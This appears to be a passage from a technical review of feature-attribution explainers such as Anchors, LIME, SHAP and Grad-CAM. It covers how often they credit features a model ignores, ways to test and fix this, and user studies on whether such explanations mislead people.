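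Lopardo and colleagues write that their results still hold with BERT, but their experiment tested only one of them. They had found that anchors for neural networks tend to contain the words whose gradients, multiplied by their TF-IDF factors, are largest. They repeated this comparison with BERT for a three-layer network on 50 restaurant reviews. The average Jaccard index was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 0.68 for the same type of network on restaurant reviews with "UNK".

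This experiment did not test the dummy property, because it included no word that the network was known to ignore. A high average also does not rule out ignored words. Suppose half of the anchors matched the predicted words exactly, and the other half had four words, three that matched a four-word prediction and one that the network ignored. The Jaccard index would be 1 for the first half and 3/5 for the second, giving an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.2, close to the reported figures. A direct test would repeat the "indie" experiment with BERT choosing the replacements.

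## How often ignored features appear, and how to test for them

To measure how often explainers violate the dummy axiom, researchers need models whose ignored features are known with certainty. They have built tests with such models mainly for images. Several of the explainers they tested credit features that the model ignores, even though these explainers do not use sampling.

### Grad-CAM and the unseen part of the image

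Grad-CAM explains an image classifier with a heatmap. The classifier's last convolutional layer produces feature maps, each showing how strongly some pattern appears at each position. For each map, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the output with respect to each value in the map, averages these gradients, and multiplies the map by the average. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

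Grad-CAM violates the dummy axiom because it averages gradients across positions. Suppose a single map has two positions, left and right, both with the value 1, and the network outputs the value on the right. The gradient is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the average is 1/2, and Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 1/2. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each position's value by its own gradient, which gives scores of 0 and 1.

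Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, built a full-size example: a model that scores how similar two images are but multiplies the left half of one image's feature maps by zero. Grad-CAM still highlighted the left half, while integrated gradients and Shapley values, computed on the same feature maps, gave it zero attribution.

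Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the error on a trained network. They used VGG16, a standard architecture, and permanently set to zero the weights applied to the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. Each position in those maps draws on a wide area of the image, so this hides only the bottom 24% of the pixels. The network still had the right answer among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without this change.

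They then made 200 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. They scored each heatmap by the norm of its hidden part (the square root of the summed squares) as a percentage of the whole map's norm. A uniformly bright heatmap would score 49. Grad-CAM averaged about 22, five related methods between 18 and 33, and EigenCAM more than 50. HiResCAM scored 0, but it left the bottom 61% of the image blank, including areas the network does use.

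An explainer that doesn't use random samples can still make this error. Grad-CAM gives the same wrong heatmap every time, so running it again would not reveal the problem.

### Null patches

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used the network itself to produce ignored features. They started with an image of random noise and optimised two patches on it. One patch raises the score of a class such as "dog". The other raises the score of a different class but is supposed to leave the "dog" score unchanged, whether or not the first patch is there. An explanation of the "dog" score should therefore give this null patch no credit. They generated 1,000 such images and tested nine explainers:

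| Explainer | How it works | Credit to the null patch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | Looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights feature maps by average gradients | 0.135 |
| IBA | Adds noise inside the network and keeps the region the prediction needs | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Variant of Grad-CAM | 0.452 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline and the input | 0.534 |
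| Guided backpropagation | Uses a modified gradient | 0.704 |
| Gradient | Uses the plain gradient | 0.835 |
| FullGrad | Combines gradients and biases from all layers | 1.00 |
| DeepSHAP | Passes approximate SHAP values back through the network | 1.03 |

Khakzar and colleagues define the measure as the null patch's share of all credit. But FullGrad highlights both patches, so its value of 1.00 makes more sense as a ratio between the two patches, with equal credit for each.

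Integrated gradients provably gives zero to every dummy feature, yet it scored 0.534, so the null patches cannot be strict dummies. The optimisation only discourages changes in the "dog" score, and only in two comparisons, in which the patch is either entirely present or entirely absent. A single pixel whose effect the other pixels cancel may still change the score. So may a half-faded patch, and integrated gradients evaluates the model on half-faded images. The table is better evidence about features that make little difference as a whole than about violations of the axiom.

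Extremal Perturbation had the best result. Like Anchors, it searches for a small part of the input that preserves the prediction. Khakzar and colleagues did not test Anchors or LIME.

### Dummy patches for object detectors

In *BSED*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023) tested explainers of object detectors, which find and label objects in an image. They masked one patch of 32 by 32 pixels at a time. If the detector's score for the object changed by less than 0.005, they counted the patch as a dummy and recorded the absolute value of the average score the explainer gave its pixels. On the COCO collection of photographs, this value averaged 0.0000014 for their own method, BSED, 0.14 for Grad-CAM, and 0.33 for the sampling-based explainer D-RISE.

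Most of BSED's apparent advantage could come from the units. BSED estimates Shapley values, so its pixel scores should add up to the detection score, which is at most 1. Kuroki and Yamasaki resized their images to roughly 600 pixels. If an image has 360,000 pixels, a map that spread a detection score of 0.5 evenly over all of them would also give each one 0.0000014. D-RISE scores don't add up to a fixed total. D-RISE sums random masks weighted by the detector's score, so even an ignored pixel gets a positive number, and only differences between pixels are meaningful. A fair comparison would divide each map by its own average before comparing the dummies' scores.

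If masking a patch once doesn't change the output, that is also only weak evidence that the patch is a dummy. When either of two wheels is enough for the model to identify a car, masking one of them changes nothing.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Another approach is to train a network on data designed so that only certain features predict the label, and to treat the other features as ignored. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show why this is unsafe. They trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An explainer that correctly left out the central objects would have failed a test based on the design of the data.

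They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. The network counts the pixels of several preset colours, but not background pixels, and predicts the most common colour. They required explainers to reach an F1 score of 0.5, where 1 means that the explainer credits all the coloured pixels and no others.

LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into segments, each of which it treats as a single feature. It failed with one standard segmentation algorithm, passed narrowly with another and passed easily with SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects. When a segment contains both an object and some background, LIME gives all its pixels the same score, so the background is scored as if it mattered as much as the object, and taking more samples can't fix this. An explainer for text would have the same problem if it scored whole phrases and then highlighted every word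 in them.

Integrated gradients failed the test with the usual black baseline and passed when the baseline had the true background colour. Background pixels also differ from a black baseline, so they can get credit.

The background pixels are not dummies either, since painting one in a preset colour would change the count. The test is closer to a test of missingness, the requirement that absent features get no credit. But it avoids a weakness of the more common tests, which remove or restore the highest-ranked pixels and measure how the output changes. One version of the network gives erratic outputs for colours it was not designed for, as trained networks often do for unfamiliar inputs. On that version, a test that restored pixels ranked the explainers in an order almost uncorrelated with the true one (correlation 0.02).

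### Planted words and sentences

Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that tests whether explainers find the words a text classifier uses. Testers plant words that give away the label, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether an explainer ranks them near the top. This can expose an explainer that misses important words, but not one that fills the lower ranks with ignored words.

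Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied the language model GPT-2 Small using features that a second network had extracted from its internal activity. They compared pairs of texts that differed by a known change in sentiment. They measured AUROC, the probability that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one (0.5 for random guessing). Attribution scored 0.792 when the change added sentiment, so an irrelevant item still ranked higher about a fifth of the time. It scored 0.520 when the change deleted sentiment.

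*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines whether six attribution methods are biased toward certain words or positions, partly using artificial sequences of periods and commas. Such a bias could put the same ignored word into every explanation, and more sampling would not remove it.

The most direct tests add irrelevant material to prompts. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, inserted random words into instructions for a language model. On average, TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. Random scores, which can't distinguish the two groups, also produced a difference of 0.017, so chance may explain a good part of the result. Horovicz and Goldshmidt did not check whether the inserted words changed the model's answers.

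Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues added that check in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). They inserted a sentence into prompts that asked a model to write or summarise code, and kept a prompt only if the output stayed exactly the same. The sentence was either nonsense, such as a claim that zebras navigate caves by sonar, or a piece of another prompt. In these tests, their explainer, FeatureSHAP, divided each prompt into at most 12 parts and gave them scores that added up to 1.

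| Task and model | Nonsense: prompts kept | Nonsense: average score | Other prompt: prompts kept | Other prompt: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 245 | 0.011 | 114 | 0.009 |
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 395 | 0.021 | 210 | 0.018 |
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 341 | 0.010 | 145 | 0.018 |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1 nano | 127 | 0.029 | 54 | 0.025 |
| Summarising, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 159 | 0.049 | 119 | 0.034 |
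| Summarising, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 284 | 0.021 | 186 | 0.019 |
| Summarising, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 203 | 0.017 | 143 | 0.017 |
| Summarising, GPT-4.1 nano | 217 | 0.034 | 148 | 0.035 |

The number of prompts kept is as informative as the scores. The benchmarks contain 1,140 coding tasks and 846 summarising tasks, most of them short enough to test. Even in the best case, the nonsense sentence left the output unchanged in only about 40% of the tasks that were short enough. Some of the other outputs may have differed by chance, but the result fits the earlier point that language models completely ignore very little of their input.

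The scores are low, with a median of zero in every row. At least half of the planted sentences scored zero, so an average of 0.049 means the rest averaged about 0.1 or more. Random scores averaged between 0.15 and 0.19, so a minority of planted sentences received more than half the credit of a typical part.

Some of that credit may be correct. Vitale and colleagues checked only that the sentence made no difference to the full prompt. With 12 parts, the sentence could be added to 2,048 combinations of the other 11. If nearly everything else is missing, a sentence about zebras may well change the code.

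The zeros are also less impressive than they look if FeatureSHAP computes its scores as TokenSHAP does. TokenSHAP takes the average similarity to the original answer over prompts that contain a part, and subtracts the average over prompts that lack it. At its lowest sampling setting, it uses only prompts with a single part removed. Suppose a prompt has three parts, and the similarity is 0.4 without part 1, 0.7 without part 2 and 1 without part 3, which the model ignores. The scores are

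$$\phi_1 = \frac{0.7+1}{2}-0.4 = 0.45,\qquad \phi_2 = \frac{0.4+1}{2}-0.7 = 0,\qquad \phi_3 = \frac{0.4+0.7}{2}-1 = -0.45.$$

The ignored part gets a large negative score, and part 2 gets zero although it matters. TokenSHAP then normalises the scores. If it does this by shifting them all so that the lowest is zero and rescaling them to sum to 1, they become 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which looks right. But the lowest-scoring part of every prompt would then get zero, even when all the parts matter.

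Vitale and colleagues report using the lowest sampling setting, although they also mention exact scores. At that setting, the original prompt is the only one without the planted sentence, and they had already selected cases where adding the sentence left the output unchanged. The planted sentence would then have the lowest score by construction.

### The missing figure for Anchors

None of these tests included Anchors. The "indie" experiment used one model with arbitrary weights, so it does not provide a general rate either. The audits by formal methods give a useful upper limit for only one dataset, 3% on loans. How often default Anchors lists ignored words in ordinary texts is still unknown.

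It would not be hard to measure how often Anchors lists words the model ignores. Lasso produces text classifiers that give many words a weight of exactly zero, and these words are true dummies if the software does not rescale documents to unit length. One could run default Anchors on several hundred texts, with a different random seed each time, and count the anchors that contain a zero-weight word. If none of 300 anchors did, the rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence.

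### What queries can prove

When a model's internals are hidden, the only evidence of which features it uses comes from running it. If a deterministic model gives different outputs for two inputs that differ in only one feature, it depends on that feature. Anyone can confirm such a witness pair by running the model twice.

Proving that the model ignores a feature is much harder. Take a text of 20 different words, each of which the explainer can keep or replace with a placeholder. For any given word, the other 19 can appear in $2^{19}$ = 524,288 combinations, and each combination gives one pair of inputs to compare, with and without the word. Every pair must be tested, because a model that depends on the word only in an untested pair could give the same answers on all the tested inputs as a model that ignores the word.

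The full check takes 1,048,576 model runs, or about 17 minutes at a thousand runs per second. For 30 words it would take 12 days, and for 40 words almost 35 years. Even then, it would prove only that removing the word has no effect. The model's output might still change if another word replaced it.

Random testing can miss even a very important word. Suppose the model answers "yes" only if all 20 words are present. If we keep each of the other 19 words with probability 1/2, removing a given word changes the answer only when all 19 stay, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288. We would need about 1.6 million random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once, three times as many as the full check. Removing the word from the complete text reveals the effect in one comparison.

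Suppose the model needs any ten of the 20 words. Removing one word from the complete text changes nothing, since 19 remain. With random removals, a word decides the answer when exactly nine of the other 19 stay, which happens 18% of the time. A sensible search therefore tries both single removals from the complete text and random removals. Neither is likely to detect a word that matters only alongside one particular selection of the others.

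A random search that finds no witness pair limits how often the word is likely to change the label, but doesn't prove that the word is a dummy. After $m$ random pairs without a change of label, we can be 95% confident that the word changes the label in fewer than about $3/m$ of such pairs, or 0.1% for 3,000 pairs. If the rest of the anchor stayed in place in all these pairs, adding the word can change the anchor's precision by at most half as much, or 0.05 percentage points. This is a good reason to leave the word out of the anchor.

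### Checking for witness pairs

This suggests that an explainer should list a feature only if it has found a witness pair for it, meaning two inputs that differ only in that feature and give different outputs. If the model is deterministic, the list will then never contain a dummy feature, regardless of the search method or the number of samples.

Finding a witness pair can take few extra model runs, because a sampling explainer has already run the model on altered copies of the text. Suppose the full text is positive and an altered copy is negative. If we restore the missing words one at a time in a fixed order, the label must become positive at some step, and the texts just before and after that step are a witness pair. Binary search can find such a step. If the text with half of the missing words restored is still negative, a change must occur in the second half of the sequence, and otherwise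 in the first half. For a Yelp review of 133 words with 67 missing, the search takes at most seven extra runs. In "great indie film, superb cast, lovely score", this procedure can find "great", "superb" or "lovely", but never "indie".

The rule suits LIME's fixed-length lists because it removes any ignored words that fill the last places, as these have no witness pair.

But the rule can also remove words that matter, if their effect is rare and the search misses it. So after removing anything from an anchor, the explainer should estimate the anchor's precision again. A witness pair also doesn't show that a feature matters to the prediction being explained. In the loan model, home ownership has a witness pair but doesn't change the prediction for an applicant with a high income.

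Random outputs are a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot gives its usual label 95% of the time and the other label 5% of the time. Two runs on the same text then disagree 9.5% of the time, and after 50 pairs an ignored word has a more than 99% chance of having at least one false witness. The explainer would have to run both texts in a promising pair many times before accepting it.

### Removing words from a finished anchor

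For Anchors, an even simpler check is to remove each word from the finished anchor in turn and leave it out if the precision holds. The default search doesn't do this.

Whether the check works depends on how the sampling is done. Suppose the software estimates the precision with and without an ignored word from two separate sets of 1,000 copies, and the true precision is 0.96 both times. The two estimates will typically differ by almost a percentage point. The ignored word will appear to help about half the time, and a rule that keeps every word that appears to help would then include it.

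Using the same copies for both estimates removes this error. Take the four copies that earlier gave the anchor "indie" an estimated precision of 0.75, and run each one again with "indie" replaced:

| Rest of the copy | "indie" kept | "indie" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| great, cast, score | positive | positive |
| film, superb, lovely | positive | positive |
| cast, score | negative | negative |
| great, film, lovely, score | positive | positive |

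The true precision is 0.875, but the estimate is 0.75 in both columns. Without "indie" in the anchor, a copy is equally likely to fall in either column, so the estimated precision is the average of the two, also 0.75, and the measured effect of "indie" is exactly zero.

This holds for any number of copies, because a deterministic model that ignores the word gives the same label in both runs. If the software drops every word whose removal does not lower the estimate, no ignored word stays in the anchor. The software must also be able to drop the last word, or an anchor consisting only of "indie" would remain. Permutation sampling also gives ignored features a score of zero, because changing them does not change the model's output.

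Using more copies only makes the check less likely to remove words that matter. If a word changes the label in 1% of pairs, a check with 100 pairs will miss the effect 37% of the time, while one with 1,000 pairs will almost never miss it. For a four-word anchor, 1,000 copies require 1,000 model runs with the anchor intact and 1,000 more for each missing word, or 5,000 in total if all the words stay. Default Anchors already needs thousands of runs, so the check might double the number of runs per explanation. With 100 copies, the check would take 500 runs and remove ignored words just as reliably.

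If a language model fills the gaps, the software has to fill them once and use the same words in both runs. Otherwise, removing "half" from "not half bad" could change the words around it. With those words held constant, the check correctly removes "half". The empty anchor that remains is not precise enough, so the search has to continue until it finds "not, bad".

Parts of both checks already exist in published methods. Whenever permutation sampling gives a feature credit in some order, the inputs before and after adding the feature form a witness pair, which the explainer could store. The algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues, which drops features one at a time, is an exact version of the removal check that uses a solver instead of samples. Either check would have removed hair and teeth from the anchor for the pit viper. MAnchors also has a removal step, but only before the main search.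 Repeating it afterward, with the same copies for both estimates, would also catch the ignored words that the search adds.

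## Whether irrelevant words in an explanation mislead people

It takes extra model runs to keep words the model ignores out of an explanation, so it matters how much harm those words do. Lopardo and colleagues call "indie" misleading, but they ran no user study to test this. Other researchers have tested explanations on people, but their results are only indirect evidence on this question.

### A true rule with a surplus word

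Suppose an explainer returns the anchor "great, indie" for the text "great indie film, superb cast, lovely score". The rule is correct, with a precision of 1, and the only false impression it gives is that "indie" contributed to the label.

Whether an irrelevant word like "indie" misleads people depends on how they read the anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues intend readers to apply an anchor only to texts that contain all its words, and to draw no conclusion about other texts. "Indie" won't mislead readers who do this, but they will be able to apply the anchor to only half as many texts.

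Many readers, however, will take the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision. A developer might conclude that the classifier favours independent films and search the training data for the source of a bias that does not exist. A film distributor might add "indie" to other texts to get them labelled positive, which would have no effect. Someone might expect "dull indie film" to get a positive label, but its score is −0.5, so the label is negative.

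Removing the surplus word prevents only some of these mistakes. If the anchor is "great", that word is sufficient for the label but not necessary. A reader may expect deleting it to change the label, but the label stays positive because "superb" and "lovely" are still there.

| What a reader might conclude | Anchor "great" | Anchor "great, indie" |
|---|---|---|
| A text with all the listed words is positive | True | True |
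| The classifier uses every listed word | True | False |
| Deleting a listed word from this text changes the label | False | False |

The dummy axiom matters only for the second conclusion, so a user study has to ask about that conclusion to measure the harm.

### Predicting what a model will do

Most user studies test the first conclusion instead. In their 2016 draft, Ribeiro and colleagues defined precision as how accurately people predict a model's behaviour, and coverage as how often people think they can predict it. For the 2018 paper, they measured both with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course.

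The students studied models that predict income and reoffending, and a system that answers questions about images. For the first two, they looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation and later a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They could answer "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues calculated precision only from the cases that they did answer. The results after one explanation were:

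| Task | No explanation: precision | No explanation: answered | LIME: precision | LIME: answered | Anchors: precision | Anchors: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 79.6% | 68.3% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Reoffending | 83.1% | 63.5% | 98.1% | 55.4% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| First image | 61.5% | 39.8% | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 31.9% |
| Second image | 68.4% | 30.8% | 76.3% | 54.2% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

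Students also worked faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task compared with 28.5 for LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. But anchors mostly helped them recognise when not to answer. Multiplying the two percentages for the income task shows that, per 100 cases, students got about 43 right and none wrong with an anchor, about 44 right and 36 wrong without any explanation, and about 61 right and 28 wrong with LIME.

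A condition that the model ignores would hardly affect these precision figures. Students would answer "I don't know" more often, but the answers they did give would still be correct. A group that saw anchors with many such conditions could also have reached a precision close to 100%.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test. They required an answer for every case so that very narrow rules would have no advantage. They also balanced the cases by whether the model was right or wrong, so people could not succeed by guessing the true label. Each person predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the researchers measured the change in accuracy. In half of the tests, people predicted outputs for new inputs. In the other half, they saw an input with the model's prediction and then predicted its output for an edited version.

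The study had 32 undergraduates and 2,166 responses. On short film reviews, people were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. Anchors raised this by 1.7 percentage points and LIME by 1.0, but both figures have a margin of error of more than 9 points, so either method could have helped or hurt accuracy. On income data, LIME improved accuracy by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Anchors improved it by 5.0 points, which was within the margin of error.

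In one of their examples, a neural network labelled the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. Only 7 of 13 people predicted the negative label after seeing an explanation from one of the methods. The anchor could not help with this prediction, whether or not the network used the word "bittersweet", because it covers only texts that contain that word.

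Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Developers therefore can't rely on users' ratings to find out whether words the model ignores are misleading people.

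### Longer rules can seem more convincing

An ignored word makes an anchor longer, which might make it less appealing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested whether people prefer short rules. They collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people recruited online. In the first of five experiments, people said which of two rules was more plausible. The rules fitted the data about equally well but usually differed in length. For example, one rule might identify edible mushrooms by smell alone, and the other by their gills, stalk, ring and spores.

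People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subject areas. For traffic accidents and films, length made no clear difference. For the quality of life in cities and for mushrooms, people found longer rules more plausible. The rank correlation between length and plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.20 for cities and 0.37 for mushrooms.

Part of the reason may be that people misread "and". In ordinary language, "he invited friends and colleagues" does not mean every guest was both. A reader of "great and indie" may similarly think each word separately supports the label. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with an entry quiz that included rules no case could satisfy because their conditions contradicted each other. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for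 longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

In another experiment, people saw rules for predicting film ratings, along with how many films matched each rule and what share of those films had the predicted rating. These figures correspond roughly to an anchor's coverage and precision. People found rules with a higher share of correct predictions more plausible, but the number of matching films had no clear effect. This is a problem for anchors because including a word the model ignores leaves precision unchanged and reduces only coverage, which readers tended to disregard.

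A rule's plausibility also depended on how relevant its conditions seemed. For cities, the perceived relevance of the most relevant-looking condition had a correlation of 0.31 with the plausibility of the whole rule. For mushrooms, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant-looking attribute and −0.11 for the average across attributes. One convincing condition may therefore lead people to accept weaker ones. In the anchor "great, indie", for example, "great" could make "indie" seem credible.

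These results concern rules about cities, films and mushrooms, not explanations of a classifier. Programs had learned all the conditions from data, so the researchers did not plant any they knew to be irrelevant. The experiments make it likely that readers would accept a surplus word, but they do not measure what readers would then believe about the model.

### Uninformative explanations and trust

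People may trust a system more when it gives an explanation, even if the explanation is empty. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) divided 30 people with a background in IT into three groups of ten. Everyone used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a fictional mother. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and the third got empty ones such as "Please enter your age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account."

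Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and all ten in the group with real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were small, and Eiband and colleagues report only descriptive results. They suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones, because comparing real explanations with none can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason.

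Explanations that look wrong can have the opposite effect. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Both results can be true, because the empty sentences in the nutrition app sounded reasonable, while a highlighted patch of background in a photograph looks odd. If an explanation lists a word the model ignores, readers probably won't notice the mistake when the word suits the subject, such as "indie" in a film review, but seeing "the" might make them distrust a classifier that works well.

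A plausible explanation does not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its prediction. People had to decide whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. They tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI.

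More recent research has focused on systems that make mistakes. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes an experiment with 162 people on misleading explanations of unreliable predictions. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how explanations and the accuracy of a system's output affect trust. An anchor that includes a word the model ignores raises a different problem, because the prediction and the rule can both be correct.

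### A direct test

Neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Hase and Bansal deliberately added an ignored feature to an explanation, and the studies of rules and empty explanations measured plausibility and trust. The claim that "indie" misleads users is therefore a reasonable guess about how people read a list, but no direct evidence supports it.

Researchers could test whether irrelevant words mislead people by using a linear classifier with known weights and showing one group the anchor "great", another "great, superb" and a third "great, indie". The second group is necessary because people might react to the length of the list rather than to the ignored word, "indie". Everyone would then say which words the classifier uses and predict its label for texts such as "dull indie film".

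The study would need to be larger than most earlier ones if it measured only prediction accuracy. Judging by the scatter in Hase and Bansal's results, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 2,600 answers per group, and they had 181 for Anchors on text. Asking directly whether the classifier uses "indie" would probably produce a larger difference and require fewer people.

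### Why the dummy axiom is not enough

Readers can also draw false conclusions from explanations that give no credit to ignored features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the total difference from the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

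Suppose a user wants to know whether small changes to a feature would affect the output, and has only the scores to go on. Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly answers "no effect", and sensitivity the probability that they correctly detect a particular effect, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

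Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

If a model has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, then by completeness the feature's score is the model's output at 2 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
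| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

The first two models have the same score but respond differently to a small change, and so do the last two. The proof generalises this by constructing a model with any given behaviour near the input and any given score, adjusting what the model does further away. This requires a class of models flexible enough to include such constructions, as neural networks of moderate size are, and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input. Uncertainty ranges would not help, because the scores in the table are exact.

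The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it allows a score of zero for features that the model uses. All four scores in the table satisfy the axiom, but the feature scores zero in the third model, which uses it, as well as in the last, which ignores it.

The proof assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent. The same ambiguity can still arise with words. Suppose a crude model of negation answers "yes" if "not" and "bad" are both present or both absent. For the text "not bad", adding "not" first changes the output from 1 to 0, and adding it second changes the output from 0 to 1. These changes average to zero, and the same is true for "bad", so both words have a Shapley value of zero even though deleting either one changes the answer. They would get the same scores if the model ignored them and always answered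 "yes".

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer drug trials in which researchers mistakenly took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. This mistake can lead people to dismiss something important. Listing a word the model ignores has the opposite effect of making people pay attention to something unimportant.

One can object that the theorem judges explainers by the least favourable model, which may be nothing like the models people train. This standard is severe even for an explainer that satisfies the dummy axiom and computes its scores exactly. A non-zero score from such an explainer proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. But a user who relied on the scores to detect dummies would still do no better than guessing by this standard, because for some models the explainer gives a score of zero to a feature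 the model uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer the objection with experiments on trained neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. These two methods use only the model's behaviour near the input, which is what both questions were about. The theorem does not cover them or Anchors, because none of the three satisfies completeness.

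Completeness is useful for a different question, namely how to divide up the difference between an output and a baseline. For questions about what happens when a feature changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, the probability of finding it is at least

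$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. There are no false alarms, because any change the user finds is real. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features.

When an explanation lists only a few words, a few well-chosen queries help a lot. A reader who sees the anchor "great, indie" could run the classifier on "film", "great film" and "indie film", and would get the labels negative, positive and negative. The first two texts differ only in "great" and get different labels, so they are a witness pair for that word. The third shows that "indie" cannot produce a positive label here by itself.
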